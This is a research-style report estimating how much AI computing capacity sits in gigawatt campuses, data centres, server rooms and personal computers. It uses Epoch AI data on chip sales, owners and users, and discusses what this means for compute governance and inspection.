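# Where AI hardware is installed: data centres, server rooms and personal computers

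## Types of site and the units for comparing them

Most of the hardware that runs artificial intelligence models consists of specialised processors called AI chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles public data on computing hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them by late 2025. AI hardware is installed in buildings ranging from industrial halls with their own electrical substations to ordinary homes.

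The type of site matters to regulators and treaty inspectors because only some sites have an outside provider that can report how the hardware is used. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) write that the most capable models are developed largely inside private companies, so governments often depend on what those companies report about themselves. They propose that governments work through the firms that supply the computing capacity. These providers already have billing records and basic data on how customers use their hardware, which Heim and colleagues think is probably enough to recognise a large training run and measure how much computation it used. This approach would miss a company that keeps a few servers in its own office or a hobbyist with a PC, because neither has an outside provider. How much that matters depends on how much computing capacity is in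 such places.

### From a gaming PC to a gigawatt campus

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which consists of huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Gaming GPUs (graphics processing units, which draw the images in video games) can do the same arithmetic, but people buy them for other purposes, and estimates of AI chip numbers usually leave them out. Training is the computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs.

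*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes a server as the smallest working unit of a data centre, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. Operators stack servers in racks, which supply power and a network connection. A cluster is a set of chips linked by connections fast enough for them to work on one task, and a single data centre may contain several clusters. Pilz and Heim say that the same clusters typically do both training and inference, so an observer cannot tell from the building alone which is happening inside.

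The smallest site is a PC with one gaming card. Codesota's *Hardware* (2026), a website that collects figures from vendors' datasheets, lists the power draw of Nvidia's RTX 5090 as 575 watts and that of the older RTX 4090 as 450 watts. A workstation is a more powerful machine at a person's desk, usually with one to four GPUs. Four RTX 5090s alone draw 2.3 kilowatts (kW), already a heavy load for an office socket.

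A server room is a room in an ordinary building that holds an organisation's servers. For AI work, the natural unit is a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which Pilz and Heim give a power capacity of 10.2 kW. Two of these servers hold 16 chips, the threshold in one proposed treaty on AI, and need about 20 kW.

A data centre is a facility built to house large numbers of computers. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 of them, of which 335 to 1,325 had a capacity above 10 megawatts (MW); both ranges are 70% confidence intervals. A typical new data centre had a capacity of about 20 MW. These counts include data centres for every purpose, such as banking and video streaming, and only a small fraction of the large ones host a supercomputer.

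The largest sites are campuses that draw around a gigawatt (1,000 MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 MW, then OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with about 824 MW. These figures include only capacity already in operation and only "IT power", the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

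The boundary between a server room and a data centre is much less natural than the boundary between a PC and a server. Pilz and Heim found no clear definition of "data centre". People use the term both for a single office room with a dozen servers and for the largest sites of the technology companies. This report draws the line at 0.1 MW, about the consumption of 100 American households, because Pilz and Heim's count of data centres starts at that size. The line is a convention and does not mark a physical difference, and newer hardware makes it look low. Nvidia now sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72. At the 1,833 watts per chip that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses, one full rack needs about 132 kW, so an office room with one such rack would count as a data centre.

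### Converting power into chips

Companies rarely publish the computing performance of a site, whereas its power capacity often becomes public, so power is the usual starting point for an estimate. Pilz and Heim divide the capacity of the site by the capacity of one server and multiply by eight. For 0.1 MW:

100 kW ÷ 10.2 kW × 8 ≈ 78 chips

The same calculation gives about 15,700 chips for 20 MW. That is 1,275 watts of server power per H100. The chip itself is rated at 700 watts, and the processors, memory and other parts around it use the rest.

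This estimate, which Pilz and Heim call simplified, leaves out cooling and everything else outside the server. Epoch AI's documentation gives figures for correcting it. Equipment such as network switches adds about 14% (plausibly 0% to 35%), which brings one H100 to 1,453 watts of IT power, and the whole building draws 1.1 to 1.7 times its IT power. With both corrections, 0.1 MW supports only about 40 to 63 H100s, and 20 MW about 8,100 to 12,500. Small sites probably belong near the bottom of these ranges, because Pilz and Heim observe that smaller data centres use proportionally more power for supporting infrastructure. The estimate could also be too low, since hardware seldom runs at full load and a site's average power consumption therefore understates its computing capacity.

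| Site | Power | Hardware that this power supports |
|---|---|---|
| PC | about 0.6 kW for the card | one gaming GPU |
| Workstation | up to about 2.3 kW for the cards | one to four GPUs |
| Server room | below 100 kW | fewer than about 78 H100s |
| Data centre | 100 kW and above; about 20 MW for a typical new one in 2023 | about 78 H100s and above; about 15,700 at 20 MW |
| Gigawatt campus | around 1,000 MW of IT power | about 690,000 H100s or 480,000 GB200s |

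The server room and data centre rows use the simple conversion. The campus row includes the 14% for other computing equipment but not cooling, because the published figures for these sites exclude it.

### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips works only as long as the chips are alike. A GB200 does far more arithmetic than an H100, and a gaming card does far less. Analysts therefore convert everything into H100-equivalents, by dividing a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips:

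H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of the H100)

The H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second (1,979 teraFLOP/s) when each number takes up 8 bits. A FLOP is one operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Epoch AI's documentation rates the GB200 at 2.53 H100-equivalents in 8-bit arithmetic, so a thousand GB200s count as 2,530 H100s. *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI's database of who holds the world's AI chips, rates Google's seventh-generation TPU at about 2.3.

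Codesota lists the RTX 5090, a gaming card, at 209.5 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the H100's 16-bit peak is about 990 teraFLOP/s, and the RTX 5090 equals 209.5 ÷ 990, or about 0.21 H100-equivalents. Five of these cards have about the same peak speed as one H100, but together they draw about 2.9 kW, roughly four times the H100's 700 watts.

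Dividing a chip's 8-bit peak by the H100's 16-bit peak doubles the result, so the TPU just mentioned would appear equivalent to 4.6 H100s. Even consistent methods can disagree. Epoch AI compares 8-bit peaks because, according to its *AI Chip Sales*, 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and for training at major laboratories. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit figure instead. A chip with the H100's 16-bit speed but no 8-bit mode would therefore count as one H100-equivalent in a 16-bit comparison and half of one in Epoch AI's. The choice makes little difference for most chips, because their speed, like the H100's, roughly doubles each time the number of bits is halved. Where it does matter, one remedy is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits. Epoch AI uses this measure, called Total Processing Performance, to compare chip prices, and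 it gives the same result for the H100 and the chip with no 8-bit mode.

The unit also changes the ranking of sites. New Carlisle leads by electrical power, but a report of the same month, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, ranks Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre by computing capacity. The type of chip probably explains the difference. New Carlisle held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's documentation gives a figure of about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power for these chips, compared with about 1,210 for the GB200. By the same reckoning, a server room just under the 0.1 MW limit could hold about 78 H100-equivalents in H100s or nearly 140 in GB200s (before overheads in both cases), so the same limit in kilowatts allows more computing capacity with each generation of chips.

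The H100-equivalent measures only peak arithmetic, which is just part of what makes hardware useful. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is typically the bottleneck, and that chips also differ in the stability of their software and in the size and speed of their memory. Each of the five gaming cards, for example, has its own 32 gigabytes of memory, so a model too large for one card has to be split across several, which exchange data over links much slower than those inside an AI server.

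H100-equivalents can greatly distort comparisons of inference capacity, even among data-centre chips. Epoch AI's index of hardware trends includes an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through a task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses a newer index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Measuring only H100-equivalents would have left out much of that growth.

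An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, so the total computation done also depends on how many hours a chip runs and how close it gets to its peak. One H100 running at full 8-bit speed for a day performs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. An RTX 5090 has a fifth of the H100's rating, but if its owner uses it for only two hours a day, it performs less than a fiftieth as many operations. The combined rating of the world's gaming cards is therefore a poor guide to the work they do, though a somewhat better guide to the work they could do if someone organised them.

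### Owner, user, country and building

It is easy to confuse who owns a chip, who uses it, which country it is in and what kind of building houses it. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data centre that opened in 2024, and its competitor Anthropic as the user. A regulator who knew only who had bought the chips would look for the training runs at the wrong company.

Ownership is the best documented of the four, because the accounts of listed companies contain evidence of chip sales. Nvidia has said repeatedly that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them buys. Epoch AI uses such evidence to attribute 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 to five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). There is less evidence about smaller owners. Epoch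 AI groups the remaining owners in a category called "Other", which would include most owners of small clusters, and has no comprehensive breakdown of it.

It is harder to establish who uses hardware than who owns it, because rental contracts leave less public evidence than sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. It estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, based on the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts at that time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million. The two estimates are close, which is reassuring, but only a handful of developers are large enough for this method to work.

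Evidence of which countries hold AI computing capacity comes from customs records and data on domestic production. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The owner's nationality is a poor substitute for these records, as American companies often build abroad. Smuggling makes the country figures less certain. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of capacity had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates smuggling in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of their resale inside China, and the two results overlap substantially.

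The least data is available on the type of building, and no published dataset sorts AI chips by it. Pilz and Heim found systematic reports on colocation data centres, where companies rent space for their own hardware, but little information on those that companies build for themselves, and they expected their sources to miss many small ones. Epoch AI tracks individual AI data centres, but it concentrates on the largest, and the sites it covers still hold only a minority of the world's AI computing capacity.

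In this report, "on-premises" means hardware at the user's own site, but Pilz and Heim apply the term to any hardware that its owner uses, even in a rented rack in someone else's data centre. If a survey finds that a company runs its AI "on-premises", the hardware may therefore be in a server room, a large data centre or part of one, and readers have to rely on the wording of the survey question to tell which.

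## Data centres owned by companies, governments and universities

Chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they have sold, but listed companies must report their revenue. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of AI chips in the world from revenue, converts that number into H100-equivalents and divides the total among owners. The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good, but the division among owners depends more on judgement.

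### From revenue to chips

For each type of chip, the basic calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × this type's share of the revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, reports its Data Center revenue separately from its revenue from gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. It splits Data Center revenue into networking equipment and "Compute", which earned $102.3 billion in the twelve months to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of Compute revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It divides the hardware revenue among chip types based mostly on what Nvidia's managers say when they present quarterly results. Hopper chips, mainly the H100 and the similar H200, brought in about 80% of the hardware revenue in 2023 and 2024.

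The price is harder to establish. In March 2024 analysts generally put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, yet in September the research firm SemiAnalysis gave a price of $20,000 to $23,000. Some reports give the price of the chip alone and others its share of a complete server. Epoch AI settled on a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, with a midpoint of about $28,200. For that year the calculation is roughly:

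$102.3 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $28,200 ≈ 2.8 million Hopper chips

The two ends of the price range give 3.2 million and 2.5 million. The full quarter-by-quarter model gives about 2.7 million, according to Epoch AI's notes on chip ownership.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on these figures when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million, a total about 2% lower. The gap is wider in computing capacity, where the model gives about 10.7 million H100-equivalents and Huang's figures give 11.6 million, because the model underestimates the number of Blackwell chips and each one counts for about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to the older generation or set Blackwell prices slightly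 too high.

The other chip designers reveal less. Epoch AI estimates the number of Google's TPUs from the AI revenue of Broadcom, which handles the chips' physical design and orders them from the manufacturer. It divides Google's share of that revenue by a price estimated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips it had deployed, and for Huawei, on outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in those for Amazon.

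Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the uncertainty in its chip counts. A computer draws a price, a revenue share and the other inputs at random from their plausible ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. Epoch AI reports the median result as the headline figure and the middle 90% of results as the interval. For most chips, the top of the interval is about twice the bottom.

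The count omits all gaming GPUs, although some people who work on AI use them. It also omits chips for cars and the processors that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Meta alone has deployed hundreds of thousands of these. It treats sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, as zero, and its records begin in 2022 or later, depending on the company. The count also includes chips that have since been retired, which inflates the total, but Epoch AI expects this to matter little because the last two years of sales make up most of the stock. Of the omissions, only gaming GPUs could much change the estimated split between data centres and other buildings, because the L40 and the Meta and Microsoft processors are also data-centre hardware.

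### The world total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the first edition of the count, put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that edition to January 8, 2026, and adds that the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put the total at roughly 20 million.

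The January figure is 5 million H100-equivalents lower than the May figure, probably because it covers a shorter period. The May figure covers chips sold by the end of 2025, and the same article puts the total sold by the end of September 2025 at about 16 million.

Not all 20 million were in operation, either. Chips go from the seller to a server maker and then to the owner, who installs them. If this takes one quarter, the capacity running at the end of 2025 was what companies had sold by the end of September, about 16 million. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 but had cut it to weeks by the end of the year, which supports the higher figure.

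The total has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. The last quarter of 2025 added roughly 4 million H100-equivalents. At that growth rate, the next three quarters would have added about 5, 6.3 and 8 million, bringing the total to nearly 40 million by the end of September 2026. This extrapolation uses rounded figures and could easily be wrong by several million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is a quarter of the 8 million extrapolated for that quarter, which is plausible, since Google owned about a quarter of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

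### Who owns the chips

The ownership estimates are for the end of 2025, so they refer to the total of 20 million. The share held by the five largest owners, known as hyperscalers, rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence to estimate how Nvidia's chips are divided among these companies. Analysts at Bloomberg estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company for 5.6%. The research firm Omdia estimated how many chips each company bought in 2024, with Microsoft well ahead at 485,000. Few such estimates existed for 2025, so Epoch AI adjusted the older shares until their total matched what Nvidia had said about its largest customers. It raised Meta's share of data-centre revenue from 11% to about 13%,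 because an 11% share would have meant that Nvidia products made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was building more for AI. It kept Microsoft's share at 21% and estimated about 9% each for Amazon and Google and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. If *h* is their share of the market and *d* their discount, they receive more chips than their share of revenue implies, by a factor of:

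(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a discount of 5% to 10%, the five companies' chip counts need to be multiplied by 1.03 to 1.06. Epoch AI makes this adjustment and concludes that the five own around 60% of the computing capacity on Nvidia chips. Their share of all AI chips is higher because Google and Amazon owned all the TPUs and Trainium chips they had designed.

| Owner | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Share of 20 million | Main evidence |
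|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers together | about 14.2 million | 71% | Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates, Broadcom's revenue |
| Google alone | about 5 million | 25% | Broadcom's revenue, analysts' estimates |
| Meta alone | 2.3 million | 11% to 12% | analysts' estimates, capital spending |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% | its own reports of power and chip numbers |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 550,000 | 3% | capacity observed at its two main sites |
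| Chinese companies, official Nvidia purchases only | 400,000 | 2% | Nvidia's revenue from China |

Google owns the most AI computing capacity by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that TPUs provide almost 4 million (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia chips provide most of the capacity at the other four hyperscalers.

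The estimate for CoreWeave is more direct, since the company's main business is renting out AI chips and it reports its power capacity every quarter. During 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW, or 1,472 watts per GPU, which is within 2% of the 1,453 watts Epoch AI had calculated from the H100's specifications. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, which reached 850 MW. Epoch AI assumed that the company filled the new capacity with the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and estimated that it had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. Including chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, Epoch AI estimates the total at roughly 852,000.

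The interval for the chips in operation looks too narrow. Epoch AI checked its estimate by multiplying CoreWeave's 850 MW by the capacity per megawatt at the Stargate site in Abilene, which gave 734,000. Epoch AI treats this as agreement, and for most purposes it is, but the figure lies outside the interval. The simulation varies only some of its inputs, so an interval can be narrow even if one of the fixed assumptions is wrong.

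The estimate for SpaceXAI comes from Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, the two data centres near Memphis that hold nearly all of its chips. It mostly leaves out chips that had arrived but were not yet running, so the company probably owned somewhat more.

The figures for China are the least reliable. Epoch AI's category covers companies based in mainland China, whether private or state-owned, and includes all of Huawei's AI chips and those Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately, and these may exceed the official Nvidia purchases. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the country's total an unanswered question. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts AI clusters using data up to July 2025. It counts only verified Chinese systems and advises treating the result as a lower bound, because the data cover few sites and China discloses little about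 its computing infrastructure.

Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's capacity, or a little over 3 million H100-equivalents, belongs to other owners. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds other than CoreWeave may own most of it. This is hard to reconcile with a third-party estimate, cited by CoreWeave, that the company is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, those 15 own less than about 850,000 H100-equivalents. For neoclouds to hold most of the remainder, smaller ones or ones in other regions would need to own roughly another 800,000 or more. The remainder also includes any small clusters in offices and laboratories.

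### Which developers use the capacity

Much of this hardware works for someone other than its owner. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the capacity that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
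| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's running capacity if 16 million were in operation and 51% if 12 million were. Epoch AI had concluded in May that the five probably used less than half.

The rest goes to less publicised uses. Google and Meta need a lot of capacity for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees. Many of these systems are now large neural networks of the same general type as those behind chatbots. Cloud companies rent chips to thousands of smaller customers, some of whom run open-weight models, while others use the chips for biology, robotics or image generation. The presence of many AI chips in a building therefore doesn't prove that a frontier developer is using them.

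It is hard to determine how much of Google's and Meta's computing capacity goes to their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Google has said that about half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also provides DeepMind's own model, Gemini, to companies. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind's work uses slightly under half of Google's total. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta divided its capacity about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems. Meta shifted its priorities towards frontier AI later that year, so its laboratory's share may have grown since.

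The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo telling investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI widens the interval because OpenAI may be biased. It also has to guess which chips use that power, because Anthropic rents from several companies and Amazon's Trainium2 does less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. However, raising the assumed share of Trainium2 from 20% to 80% lowers the result by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million. A more serious discrepancy is that Anthropic reportedly spent just 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, although, according to the memo, it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year could each explain part of this.

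OpenAI's division of computing capacity between research, training and inference is the best documented. In 2025 about half of its capacity went to research and development, which includes training, and half to running its products for around a billion users. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, mostly for experiments rather than the final training runs for released models. If the 2024 pattern persisted in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's capacity. Research and training still made up most of Anthropic's spending on computing in 2025.

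These shares are changing quickly. OpenAI's capacity rose about 17-fold in two years, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, and in 2025 it quadrupled while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined share of 20%, which grows by a third each year and reaches 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% within five. Such growth would require enormous sums, and Epoch AI does not present it as a forecast, but it does expect the two companies' share to rise over the next few years. If that happens, a handful of companies will use more of the world's AI capacity even if its ownership hardly changes.

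### Governments and universities

These estimates have no separate category for governments and universities. Outside China, their chips are counted under "Other", along with those of every company too small to appear separately. For example, AMD designed its MI300A chip mainly for scientific computing, and its users include US national laboratories. Epoch AI counts all MI300A chips under "Other" and does not estimate how many each laboratory has.

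Nvidia attributes 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 to "sovereign AI", mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. "Sovereign AI" is a marketing term for projects meant to strengthen a country's own AI capabilities. The figure does not measure government ownership, because corporations, many of them neoclouds, own these projects, although governments usually promote them.

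The unallocated part of Nvidia's sales, about 16% of the world total, gives a rough ceiling on the share owned by governments and universities. Epoch AI suggests that neoclouds may own more than half of this part. If so, less than about 8% of the world total is left for governments and universities, and they share it with ordinary companies such as the carmaker Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025. AMD's scientific chips would add something to the public share, as would machines built from chips that the count does not cover. Even so, governments and universities outside China probably own well under a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. The neocloud share is a guess, however, and governments and universities could hold more if neoclouds own little of the unallocated part.

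The cost of a large machine also makes a high public share unlikely. One per cent of the capacity sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would require about 79,000 GB200 chips and 165 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre, including its chips, costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so a machine of this size would cost about $6.3 billion. If the world's stock then tripled in a year, as it did in 2025, the machine's share would fall to a third of one per cent.

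Public machines also fall behind in training. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, the computation used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold per year since 2010. If a university opened a machine just large enough to train such a model in a reasonable time, it would need about four times the capacity to train the next year's models in the same time, and about 17 times after two years. A public body that buys one machine and keeps it for several years can still do a great deal of science with it, but the machine soon becomes too small to compete in training the largest models.

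The number of AI chips at classified sites is unknown. A count based on revenue can still include them, because Nvidia records a sale whether or not the buyer's building is publicly listed. If an intelligence agency bought chips through a server maker, they would be included in the world total, probably under "Other". If a cloud company owned the chips and ran them for the agency, they would be counted under that company's name. In both cases the chips would be counted, though their location and use would stay secret. Chips that a government had made in secret would not be counted.

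### How much capacity has a known address

The large owners almost certainly keep their chips in data centres. A server room holds no more than about 140 H100-equivalents, so the hyperscalers would need more than 100,000 such rooms for their 14.2 million, and CoreWeave would need at least 8,500 for its 850 MW. The hyperscalers own 71% of the world's capacity, and adding CoreWeave and SpaceXAI brings the share that is almost certainly in data centres to about 78%. Epoch AI says the remaining owners' purchases probably also go mostly to commercial-scale data centres, but it gives no figure.

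The company that owns the chips often does not own the building. Oracle leases its data centres and spends the vast majority of its capital budget on the equipment inside. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, OpenAI uses them, and two other companies, Crusoe and Blue Owl, own all or part of the site. An inspector with a list of chip owners would still have to find out where each owner rents space.

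Epoch AI approaches the question from the other side, by looking for the sites themselves. It launched a public database of large AI data centres with Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and draws on satellite images, building permits and company statements. By late November 2026 the database covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. This edition puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, well above the 946 MW in the ranking from earlier that month, which makes it the largest known site by power as well as by computing capacity. The five largest sites appear below, with a big Chinese one for comparison:

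| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

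The figures for Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Huawei's Ascend chips deliver well under half as much computing capacity per megawatt as Nvidia's chips at Colossus 2, so comparing the two countries by electrical power alone would overstate China's computing capacity relative to that of the United States.

Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026, that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in operation worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because both the capacity in the database and the world total are uncertain. The estimate of a single site's IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and the world total depends on chip sales and how long installation takes. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had put the coverage at 44%, with 86 sites. Adding 13 sites raised the coverage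 by only two percentage points, probably because worldwide capacity was also growing.

The coverage figure can also be used to check the total for 2026. The five largest sites average about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. If all 99 sites matched that average, they would hold about 17 million, and the world would have had about 37 million in operation. Older and smaller sites probably have fewer per megawatt, so the true figure may be a few million lower. This is compatible with the extrapolation of nearly 40 million sold by the end of September. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI's coverage estimate uses its own count of chip sales, but they suggest that the five largest sites hold roughly an eighth of the world's running capacity.

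Epoch AI has no address for the other half of the world's capacity, but that half could also be in large sites. With some exceptions, the database includes only data centres that began operating in 2024 or later, and most of its entries are in the United States. It may therefore be missing a hyperscaler's older buildings, or a new one in a country that publishes no permits, even if they are large. Epoch AI also warns that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. It acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a significant amount of capacity. These can still be far larger than a server room, since 100 MW is a thousand times a server room's upper limit.

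The ownership figures support the same conclusion. If the hyperscalers still held about 71% of the world's capacity in late 2026, and the database covered 46%, then at least 25% of the world's capacity belonged to hyperscalers and was outside the database. The real figure would be higher, since Colossus 2 and some other sites in the database belong to other companies. At the central coverage estimate, about half or more of the unlocated capacity therefore belongs to the five hyperscalers, which keep their chips in large data centres. This argument fails at the upper end of the coverage interval.

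## Server rooms and small on-premises clusters

Hospitals, banks, manufacturers, university departments and start-ups keep AI servers in ordinary buildings. A typical installation is one or a few servers with eight GPUs each, in a room that may also hold the organisation's file and email servers. These owners are hard to trace because they usually buy from a server maker or distributor rather than from the chip designer. Nvidia says in its annual report, quoted by Epoch AI, that it can only estimate how much these indirect customers buy.

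### Why organisations keep their own servers

Epoch AI mentions greater control and data privacy among the reasons for buying AI hardware instead of renting it. A hospital that runs a model on its own server can analyse patient records without sending them to another company. Some organisations must also follow laws about where they may process data. A factory where cameras inspect parts on a moving line needs quick responses. A server in the same building can provide them, and it keeps working if the internet connection fails.

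Whether owning is cheaper depends on how steadily the organisation uses the hardware. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, collected public price listings and found that H100 servers generally cost about $35,000 per GPU, or $280,000 for a server with eight. Epoch AI assumes a rental price of $2 per hour for an H100 in 2025. At these prices, the purchase pays for itself after:

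$280,000 ÷ (8 × $2 per hour) = 17,500 hours

A server recovers its price after two years of continuous use. You et al. think a chip probably lasts three to six years, so buying is cheaper if the server is busy for more than 67% of a three-year life or 33% of a six-year life. Electricity, cooling and staff raise these thresholds. A bank that checks transactions day and night could easily pass them, but an office that uses its server for 2,000 working hours a year would need almost nine years to recover the price.

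Servers have also become more expensive. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the market research firm IDC, report in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion* that the average price of a server with GPUs rose from about $118,600 to nearly $170,200 in the year to the second quarter of 2026. They attribute the increase mainly to the cost and scarcity of memory. Small purchases become harder to justify unless the price of renting servers rises equally fast.

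### An upper bound from chip ownership

Epoch AI thinks that neoclouds may own most of the remainder, the roughly one quarter of Nvidia's capacity that has no named owner. If they own at least half of it, the most that everyone else can own is:

25% × 50% = 12.5% of Nvidia's AI computing capacity

Half of the remainder was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 8% of the world total across all chipmakers.

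Server rooms can hold only part of this 8%, because the group of owners includes organisations with very large sites, such as Tesla. It also includes companies in many industries that have their own data centres, and probably some government-backed projects.

The remainder also includes smuggled chips, because Epoch AI assumes that they did not come from the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceXAI. If its highest estimate for China, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, were right and neoclouds owned half of the remainder, almost nothing would be left for hospitals, banks and universities elsewhere. However, some chips may be counted in both groups, since many smuggled chips apparently passed through smaller Asian cloud companies. Some smuggled chips may also have ended up in Chinese server rooms.

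This upper bound is rough, mainly because the neocloud share is a guess. If neoclouds own three-quarters of the remainder, the bound for everyone else falls to 4% of the world's capacity. If the only neoclouds were CoreWeave and the 15 that are together smaller than it, the bound would rise to about 2.35 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the world's capacity.

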